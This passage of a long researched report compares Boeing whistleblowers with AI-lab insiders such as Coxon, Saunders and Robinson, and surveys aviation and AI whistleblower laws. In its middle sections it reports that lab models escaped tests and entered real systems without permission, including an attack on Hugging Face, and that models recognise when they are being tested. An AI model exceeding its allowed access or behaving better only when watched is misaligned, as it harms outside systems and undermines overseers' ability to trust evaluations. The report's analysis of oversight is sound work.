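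Aschenbrenner's memo makes Saunders's claim more plausible, since Aschenbrenner warned about security separately and before he was fired. But both men worked on the same team, and Saunders didn't publish technical details that an outside expert could check. He was also describing the past. He predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and doubted that it would be ready in time. His claim is believable but less well supported than those about GPT-4o and computing power.

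### The Senate hearing of September 17

Saunders and Toner testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal. The other witnesses were Margaret Mitchell, who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and David Evan Harris, who had worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Meta. Hendrix (2024) published the transcript in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*.

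Blumenthal asked whether AI companies rewarded employees for safety or for getting to market quickly. Saunders said that OpenAI often told customers a release date before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics influenced the decision. He said the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they slowed its researchers. He blamed the "enormous incentive" to be seen as the leader in AI, which he said applied to the whole industry.

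The Washington Post's account of the GPT-4o launch fits this description closely, but it covers only one launch. Saunders had left three months before it, so he must have been describing earlier launches.

Mitchell and Harris had seen a similar problem at other companies. Both said that safety work hurt people's careers because they couldn't get credit for preventing a disaster. Harris recalled someone at Facebook who found his team's work interesting but for that reason would never join it.

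Saunders also thought it plausible that a company could build AGI in as little as three years, which would be September 2027. When Senator Josh Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, but said they might well be wrong.

Hawley then read her a statement in which Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI tested new systems extensively and consulted outside experts before releasing them. He asked if it was accurate. Toner said that the company's work could be described that way, but that a company could keep such a promise in many ways. It could involve its safety team from the start of a product's design, or give the team a finished product two weeks before launch and ask it to do its best.

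Toner thought the main problem for potential whistleblowers was that so few rules applied to AI that many of the practices that worried employees "are not illegal". It was unclear whether existing protections covered people who reported these practices. She said an employee might have to guess whether a safety problem was enough of a financial issue for the SEC. Saunders wanted protection for people who report a risk to society even if they don't suspect a crime, and lawmakers have since taken up the idea.

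The OpenAI whistleblowers who went to the SEC in July 2024 used a law that applied to their contracts, but no similar law covered a week of hurried testing.

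## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and other departures of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Other people had left AI labs with similar warnings, including several in 2024, but none had reached nearly as many people. Colleagues still at Anthropic then said publicly that he had accurately described how dangerous they believed AI to be. Coxon did not report a broken rule or a specific incident, so his warning is harder to check than the 2024 complaints about GPT-4o's testing.

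### Two earlier departures in 2026

In January, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to "sexual discrimination against a male employee", an allegation she denies.

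The timing is suspicious but not conclusive, because a person who has just criticized a launch can also be the subject of a genuine complaint. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know when the complaint about her arrived and how OpenAI had handled similar ones. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that employees who remain will notice. Koch runs AIWI, the group that supports AI whistleblowers, so the article is not neutral.

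In February Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team, warning in a post that "the world is in peril". The post drew about 1 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The incidents of summer 2026

Within about a week of each other that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems without permission. OpenAI's models had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC7 Los Angeles.

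In 2024, most of the researchers who left OpenAI over safety were worried about systems that nobody had built yet. By September 2026, the public had read about models attacking real companies without being asked to. These incidents made it much easier to believe that a lab could lose control of a model, though they don't show that AI could kill everyone.

They also worried people inside the labs. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the number above 1,300, perhaps because more people signed later. The signatories included Anthropic cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki again urged the industry to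 slow down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026).

### What Coxon said

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from enormous amounts of data. He announced his resignation in seven posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives expressed this fear privately but tried to sound more sensible in the press.

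He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Anthropic's staff understood the stakes, he wrote, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would act responsibly. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

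The day after he resigned, Coxon said in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was concerned about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". This forecast was a more modest claim than his statement on X that neither company was acting responsibly.

He described one firsthand observation, saying it was "just a daily fact" of working with the models that they recognized when someone was testing them. A model that recognizes a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, which makes good test results less reassuring.

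Coxon said he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before any of his equity there vested. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make his tenure about two months. Either way, he had little time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions, and he had worked on pretraining, not safety. He also still held equity in OpenAI. But he had given up a stake in a company that was about to go public, which is some evidence that he meant what he said.

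### The colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

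Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Two safety employees at OpenAI wrote, also in a personal capacity, that the labs should slow down.

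These replies are very good evidence that Coxon described his colleagues' beliefs accurately, but weaker evidence that the beliefs are true. Hubinger, Marks and Benton have seen research that outsiders haven't, but people who already fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction by counting past cases, so Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal judgment.

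The judgment was not unusual, though. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. When the question was specifically about humans losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10 percent.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison explains why the public was so alarmed by a number that researchers had discussed for years. But an estimate like Hubinger's isn't based on anything comparable to an aircraft's safety record, which comes from millions of flights.

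### What the companies and politicians said

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic later told CBS that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", while OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a CNN interview on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, paddo reports.

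Politicians from both US parties responded within about two days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, although paddo notes he was already drafting one. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had recently introduced her own AI bill, said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

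### Was it marketing?

Many skeptics suspected that the warnings were good for business. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a valuation that might reach $2 trillion, and warning that its product could end the world implied that the product was very powerful. Serazio makes this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Axios reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that other critics thought the labs wanted regulation to protect them from smaller competitors. The Axios reporters were not persuaded, because they had spent months talking to dozens of people inside the companies who sounded increasingly frightened.

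Coxon anticipated the accusation that he was promoting Anthropic and wrote that this was "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His posts also make marketing an unlikely motive, since he accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly and suggested a temporary ban on improving models, which would hurt its business. It is more reasonable to suspect a chief executive of marketing, since chief executives can benefit from sounding both powerful and responsible.

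The investor Azeem Azhar wrote that if Anthropic seriously believed in the risk, the company should disclose it in its filing for the share sale. This is a sensible test, because a company can face lawsuits for misleading investors.

Skeptics also noticed that The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three AI policy accounts shared the post within 15 minutes. He had evidently planned the announcement with some care. The planning doesn't make what he said less true, and it can't explain why Hubinger agreed.

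Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never said what people should do about the danger. Coxon did mention a temporary ban, but The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message* notes that it was unclear who would agree to one, what it would cover and how anyone would enforce it.

### How far the warning spread

The Associated Press reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. X counts views, and one person can account for several, so the number of people was probably lower. The posts still reached far more people than earlier resignations did.

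| Resignation | Views on X |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | 169 million by September 13 |

Lichtenberg argues that the public was more receptive by September. Opinion had turned against data centers in February and March, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos poll 64 percent of respondents said building them rapidly was not a good thing. People who were already angry about electricity bills may have been more willing to believe the worst about AI companies.

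Lichtenberg also suggests an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, even without new evidence. According to paddo, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz favored the term "preference cascade", in which people reveal something they already believed once others have made it safe to say. Mowshowitz's explanation seems to fit the researchers, who had held these views for years, while Lichtenberg's may fit the wider public better.

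Earlier research gave little reason to expect such a response. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. The Existential Risk Observatory had asked 300 people to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and 24 percent mentioned AI or something like it. With a sample that small, the true share could easily be five points higher or lower. Repeating the survey would measure Coxon's effect better than counting views would, because it would show whether people remembered the warning.

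On September 15, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*, that public attention to AI risk had surged since Coxon's post. They said chief executives' calls for a slowdown had "further fueled" that attention.

### The chief executives' calls for a slowdown

On September 12, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown. By September 14, the Associated Press had reported new warnings from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI (*New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026).

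The dates help separate Coxon's effect from the executives'. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views by September 10, and Cruz, Sanders and the British politicians had already responded, so Amodei's essay can't have caused any of that. After September 12, it is impossible to say how much of the attention was due to Coxon and how much to the executives. Even in the first few days, Coxon's effect is hard to isolate, because Hubinger's reply made the story much bigger and OpenAI announced a famous mathematical result on the day Coxon resigned.

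Anthropic was probably moving toward the position in Amodei's essay calling for an AI slowdown regardless of Coxon's resignation, though the resignation may have affected when the essay appeared. The New York Times noted that it came "just days after" Coxon resigned, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). But Anthropic had already asked in June for the "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI systems were now helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

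Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", whereas Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary. Because of this difference, paddo argued that Amodei's agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing".

That is a little unfair, because the essay did commit Anthropic to giving outside evaluators, such as the testing organization METR, a desk and an access badge inside the company. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, notes that the plan's other two steps were only requests to the rest of the industry. Amodei acknowledged that outsiders were needed because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

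### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's reports for 12 product launches. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on October 3. He thought AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next too quickly to take enough care. He wanted labs to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

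Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack as an example, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

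Learning from failure is reasonable when the failures are small, and some problems probably appear only once many people use a product. Robinson objected that nobody can be sure the next failure will be small. His argument is more specific than Coxon's, and he had worked much closer to launch decisions. However, he blamed OpenAI's culture, which is harder for an outsider to inspect than a missing test or a broken rule.

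OpenAI replied that it was continuing to improve its safety measures. Around the same time, it reportedly dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch's report did not connect those dismissals to Robinson's resignation.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, its former head of alignment, to its board and safety committee on September 9. Christiano had warned that people would "permanently lose control" of superintelligence built without better alignment methods. The appointment came the day after Coxon's posts, but OpenAI had probably chosen him before then.

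Before Coxon's posts, both companies had taken steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done over the summer. Nolan describes these steps as partly a response to the July letter. That letter, which came from people who had not resigned, is therefore the insider warning with the strongest evidence of having had an effect.

There is no evidence that Coxon's resignation led Anthropic to admit outside evaluators. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon, but did not give the resignation as a reason for the policy. The resignations probably made it harder for either company to do nothing, but the companies cited the incidents and the growing abilities of their models as their reasons.

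By late September, AI companies were discussing whether to audit one another, and in October six of them signed an accord with the White House, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*.

Anthropic still went ahead with its share sale. On November 18, the Center for AI Safety released a statement criticizing the company for taking severe risks. The statement has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion the next day in the largest initial public offering on record.

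## What the law protects in aviation and in AI

Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before he criticized it, so the company could no longer fire him. Workers who want to report a danger and keep their jobs need legal protection, which in the United States depends heavily on their industry. Congress has not yet passed a whistleblower law for AI. It passed such laws for nuclear energy in 1978, federal agencies in 1989 and airlines in 2000, as Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recounts.

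### From airlines to aircraft manufacturers

The aviation whistleblower law is AIR21, the *Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century* (2000). It originally covered airlines and their contractors and subcontractors, but did not name aircraft manufacturers. A Boeing employee could still argue that Boeing was a contractor to the airlines that bought its aircraft. That argument had a fair chance of succeeding, because OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid* (2026) cites a case in which a company that made aircraft parts counted as such a contractor.

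Congress removed most of the doubt in December 2020, when it used the *Aircraft Certification Safety and Accountability Act* (2020) to rewrite the clause. AIR21 now applies to any company that holds an FAA certificate for an aircraft's design, production or airworthiness, and to its contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. It has therefore clearly protected Boeing's own employees since then, and former employees and job applicants can also use it.

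Definitions like these can decide a case before anyone looks at the evidence. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Many failed because the person worked for a subsidiary, according to *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). Congress extended the protection to employees of subsidiaries in 2010.

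### What counts as a protected report

AIR21 protects a worker who tells an employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of an FAA rule or another federal aviation safety law. A complaint to a supervisor is enough. The worker doesn't have to know which rule applies, but has to describe the problem in enough detail for someone to investigate. The law also protects people who testify, and those who refuse work they reasonably believe would break a safety rule, such as an inspector who won't sign off on an unfinished job.

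The law can also protect a worker who is wrong about a violation. OSHA tells its investigators to ask whether the worker really believed there was a violation, and whether a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have believed it. Sam Salehpour, for instance, would need a reasonable belief that workers had broken the rules for filling gaps in the 787, but he would not have to prove that the gaps are dangerous.

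AIR21 does not mention reports to journalists, so a worker who goes to a newspaper first takes a bigger risk than one who calls the FAA. It also does not protect workers who deliberately break a safety rule without being told to.

### How an AIR21 complaint proceeds

1. The worker complains to OSHA, the Labor Department agency that handled John Barnett's case, within 90 days of the firing, transfer or other punishment. A phone call is enough.
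2. OSHA checks that the complaint describes a protected report, an employer who knew or suspected who had made it, a punishment and some reason to connect them.
3. OSHA investigates and decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated.
4. Either side can object within 30 days and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge, who considers the evidence afresh.
5. The loser can appeal to a review board in the Labor Department and then to a federal appeals court.

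The 90-day deadline is short for someone who has just lost a job and may not have a lawyer. Joshua Dean, the auditor Spirit AeroSystems fired, missed it.

The burden of proof is more generous to the worker, who only has to show that the report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it affected the decision in any way, alone or with other factors. Suppose a manager fires an inspector partly for being late and partly for reporting a missing bolt. The inspector wins unless the company shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them for lateness alone.

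A worker who wins gets the job back, with back pay, compensation and legal costs. If OSHA orders reinstatement, the order normally applies even while the company appeals. A worker who files a frivolous complaint may have to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees. Aviation whistleblowers have no reward program, unlike people who report car safety defects to the Department of Transportation, according to Whistleblower Network News' *FAA Reauthorization Act Tweaks Airline Safety Whistleblower Protections*.

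The main weakness of AIR21 is probably delay. Congress gave the Labor Department 60 days to investigate a complaint and 120 days after a hearing to issue a final order. OSHA took until 2020 to decide the complaint Barnett filed in January 2017. Some whistleblower laws let people take a delayed case to federal court, but AIR21 does not. A company with plenty of lawyers can wait much more easily than a person without a salary.

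### Briahna O'Neill's lawsuit against Wisk

Briahna O'Neill, a former software manager at Boeing's air-taxi subsidiary Wisk Aero, sued both companies in California on June 29, 2026. She alleges that Wisk fired her for objecting to cuts in software testing. Wisk and Boeing have declined to comment, and O'Neill has not proved her claims in court, according to AVweb's *Former Wisk Manager Sues Over Alleged eVTOL Software Testing Issues*.

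Wisk is developing an electric aircraft that will carry four passengers without a pilot. O'Neill led work on integrating its flight control and navigation software. AIN's *Wisk and Boeing Sued over eVTOL Software Safety Claims* (2026) gives the fullest account of her complaint. She says the team that wrote this software had done no unit testing, in which engineers check each small piece of a program separately. She alleges that by January 2025 the software had about 1,200 known defects, compared with 12 to 15 in the ground control software her own team had built. These counts alone don't show how serious the problem was, because the programs may have differed greatly in size and complexity, and a defect could be anything from a misspelled label to a loss of control.

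Wisk planned to fly its new aircraft for the first time in May 2025. O'Neill proposed a testing schedule, but she says the chief technology officer would not authorize it. She says that in March a senior director told her Wisk did not have "the luxury of waiting another two weeks" and decided to test less to meet the deadline.

On March 19, O'Neill filed a report through Wisk's internal safety system. She said the cuts violated DO-178C, an aviation software standard that the FAA recognizes. Two days later she spoke to the head of safety. Wisk fired her on March 31. By her account, her manager cited an "environment that hinders collaboration" and "program delays". The aircraft did not fly until December, so cutting the tests evidently did not help Wisk meet its deadline.

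O'Neill is suing under California labor law, but her allegations also illustrate how AIR21 works. AIR21 protects internal reports of suspected breaches of aviation standards. Wisk might reply that its prototypes did not have to meet the standard yet. A Wisk executive told AIN that they were "company conforming", meaning Wisk built them without the extra oversight and documents the FAA requires for certification. Even if Wisk is right, AIR21 could still protect O'Neill as long as her mistake was reasonable.

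O'Neill might have more trouble showing that AIR21 applies to Wisk, which doesn't expect to carry passengers commercially until 2030 and so has no approved design for this aircraft. But Wisk may hold an airworthiness certificate for its test flights, and she argues that Boeing jointly employed her. She says Boeing employees "on loan" made up about a quarter of Wisk's workforce in July 2025.

Wisk fired O'Neill 12 days after her report, and OSHA treats close timing as evidence of a connection. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Complaints about her from before March 19 would help Wisk's case. Citing "program delays" is riskier for the company, because if she caused delays by insisting on tests, that reason is hard to separate from her safety concern.

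The deadline would have been the simplest obstacle. It would have expired 90 days after her dismissal, on June 29, 2025, exactly a year before she sued. California gives workers longer and lets them go straight to court. The court scheduled a case management conference for December 2, 2026.

### The same engineer at an AI lab

Suppose O'Neill had worked at an AI lab and her managers had cut two weeks of safety tests to meet a launch date. She might have just as good a reason to worry, but she would have no equivalent of DO-178C to cite. California's main whistleblower law protects reports of suspected violations of the law. If the tests were voluntary, cutting them short might not break any law, so her report might not be protected.

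*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a harder case. A lab discovers that users can get its new model to carry out cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, it releases the model with safeguards that its employees think are easy to get around, and publicly misrepresents the test results. An employee then tells a government agency in confidence. Bullock and Arnold doubted that the employee, if fired, would have any recourse under the law in mid-2025.

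A lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI may test part of this problem. In June 2026 a former engineer alleged that xAI had fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about safety, discriminatory bias and other risks of its chatbot, Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. He now runs an AI safety think tank, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Concerns about discrimination may be easier to connect to an existing law than general concerns about an unsafe chatbot.

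Sarbanes-Oxley may also protect employees of listed companies if their warning involves securities or shareholder fraud, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. This matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. The Act may protect a researcher there who warns that the company has misled investors about a model's dangers, but not one who warns only that the model is dangerous.

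### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect some warnings about dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with two fellow Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report three things:

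- a violation of federal law connected with AI
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security
- a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology

The last of these fits what William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner said about OpenAI's security. Workers could go to a supervisor, someone else in the company with the authority to act, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress. As under AIR21, a reasonable belief would be enough.

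The bill borrows AIR21's procedure and burden of proof but, unlike AIR21, lets the worker take the case to a federal jury if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days. Under such a rule, Barnett could have gone to court in July 2017. The bill also doubles back pay and bars companies from using contracts or forced arbitration to take these rights away. It allows up to six years for the court case, but the worker has to complain to the Labor Department first, and AIR21's 90-day deadline seems to apply to that complaint.

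Gitau and colleagues, who support the bill, object to the words "appropriately respond". They argue that a whistleblower would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and that the company could point to almost any response in its defense. The wording is a weakness, but they may overstate the problem, because the whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate.

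They also point out that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators. A researcher whose organization tests a lab's model under a partnership is not the lab's employee or contractor, so the bill may not stop the lab from punishing them. This gap is becoming more important because, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

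Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would make a secrecy agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower but would not punish a company for asking people to sign one. Securities rules already punish companies for this. It is also unclear whether the bill would stop a company from taking back equity, the threat that made OpenAI's exit agreements powerful.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress begins in January must be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues report that three newer bills would create a federal AI regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Any of them would give AI workers more rules to cite and an official to contact.

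### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects reports of violations of the act and of a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The cyberattacks Bullock and Arnold imagined would not meet that threshold if they caused only tens of millions of dollars in damage and hurt few people. But SB 53 also forbids certain false statements about catastrophic risks and about how a company follows its safety framework, so the employee might be able to report the misrepresented tests instead.

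SB 53's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone like Coxon, who worked on pretraining, might not qualify. Late amendments narrowed eligibility, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The word "illusion" is a bit strong, because other employees can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to keep reports from any director or officer accused in them. A similar rule for managers might have helped Sam Mohawk, whose report Boeing allegedly sent to the managers he had accused.

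New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mainly governs what large developers must publish and report to the state. Their workers' protection comes from section 740 of the state's labor law, which covers private employers generally. It protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. Workers usually have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body.

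The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the EU AI Act since August 2026, and its AI Office opened an online reporting channel in November 2025. A worker's report must concern a breach, so describing a danger is not enough by itself. However, the Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger may itself be a breach. A researcher in San Francisco could submit a report, but European law probably could not save their job.

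| Law | Status in December 2026 | Workers it protects | What they can report | Where they can report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR21 | In force | Workers at airlines, aircraft manufacturers and their contractors and suppliers | Suspected violations of aviation safety rules | Employer, federal government |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Proposed | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, poor responses to substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses | Employer, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
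| California SB 53 | In force | Employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks | Dangers from catastrophic risks, violations of SB 53 | Employer, state attorney general, federal authorities |
| New York RAISE Act and labor law section 740 | RAISE begins January 1, 2027; section 740 in force | Current and former employees, some contractors | Violations of law, substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Employer, public bodies |
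| EU AI Act and whistleblower rules | In force | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Employer, national authorities, AI Office; the public in limited cases |

### Trade secrets and vague dangers

A law that protected every disclosure could help a disgruntled employee hand valuable secrets to a competitor. This is a serious concern in AI, where a few pages of notes might reveal the result of months of expensive research. Bullock and Arnold reply that the federal bill protects only reports made inside the company or to appropriate officials. Federal trade secret law already lets people give secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of the law, so the bill would extend an existing idea to reports of dangers that may be legal.

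The drawback of this restriction is that officials may ignore a warning or lack the power to act on it. Journalists, not regulators, exposed OpenAI's exit agreements. Gitau and colleagues would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent, much as the EU does. This would help a worker whose report leads to no action, but it would also bring back the problem of who decides that a channel has failed.

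Critics can also argue that "substantial and specific danger" is too vague. AI researchers disagree greatly about risk, and a company can't easily tell in advance which warnings the law would protect. But the same phrase has protected federal employees for decades, so courts would have past decisions to draw on. The phrase also has limits. Bullock and Arnold think it would probably not cover fears of "highly speculative future harms."

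That seems a reasonable limit for a law about firing people. Officials can check an employee's report that a particular model helped testers plan an attack, but they mostly can't check a prediction that AI will kill everyone by 2030. Many of the best-known warnings from AI labs are predictions of this kind, so even a strong federal law would leave them largely unprotected.

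## What the Boeing and AI cases share and where they differ

A law can protect a worker who gives a warning, but other people still have to decide whether to believe the warning. The table compares 11 of the warnings described so far.

| Person | Claim | Could anyone check it? | Who checked it | Result | From warning to action | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Pierson | The 737 factory was too disorganized to build safely | Yes, from production records | Reporters, a House committee | Disorder confirmed, link to the crashes unproven | 10 months to a lower production rate, after a second crash | Retired early |
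| John Barnett | The 787 factory was losing defective parts | Yes, from parts records | FAA | Substantiated in part | Two months to the FAA's findings | Spent seven years on a retaliation case and died by suicide |
| Sam Salehpour | Workers left dangerous gaps in 787 fuselages | The gaps, yes; the danger, only with tests | Boeing, the FAA, a retired Boeing engineer | Gaps confirmed, danger disputed | No published FAA verdict after almost three years | Boeing moved him to another program |
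| Joshua Dean | 737 fuselages had misdrilled holes | Yes, by inspection | Boeing | Boeing found holes in the same area | 10 months | Spirit fired him; he later died of an infection |
| Sam Mohawk | The 737 factory lost defective parts and hid others from the FAA | Partly, from records | Boeing, the FAA | Weak controls confirmed, hiding not confirmed | Unclear | Alleges retaliation |
| Briahna O'Neill | Wisk cut software tests to meet a flight date | Yes, from test records | Nobody yet in public | Unproven, lawsuit pending | None known | Wisk fired her |
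| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI's exit terms silenced former employees | Yes, from the contracts | Vox | Confirmed | About a week after Vox's first article | Gave up his equity, then kept it |
| Anonymous OpenAI staff | OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests | The schedule, yes; whether it was long enough, hardly | The Washington Post | One week of tests confirmed, adequacy disputed | OpenAI promised more time when the story appeared | Stayed anonymous |
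| Jan Leike | OpenAI kept its safety team short of computing power | Yes, from internal records | Fortune | Six sources agreed | None; OpenAI dissolved the team | Joined Anthropic |
| William Saunders | Weak security let employees steal OpenAI's models | Yes, with inside access | Nobody in public | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Had already resigned |
| Jacob Coxon | AI labs are racing to build something that could kill everyone | His colleagues' beliefs, yes; the forecast, no | His colleagues | Beliefs confirmed, forecast open | No action clearly due to him | Gave up unvested equity |

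In both industries, outsiders could usually confirm a claim if there were records of what it described. The missing parts Barnett reported and OpenAI's exit agreements both left paperwork. But being right did not protect people. Barnett and Dean were at least partly right and fared worse than Coxon, whose forecast nobody can confirm yet.

We can't use the table to work out how often insiders are right, because these are famous cases, and reporters and senators tend to choose claims that already have some evidence.

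Several of these people were also in employment disputes, which gave their employers another way to explain their warnings. Spirit, for example, said Dean had falsified audits. But Dean could have done his job badly and still been right about the holes. A possible grudge matters much more when a claim rests only on the person's word, as Santiago Paredes's account of Spirit mostly does.

### Setting the date before the safety work

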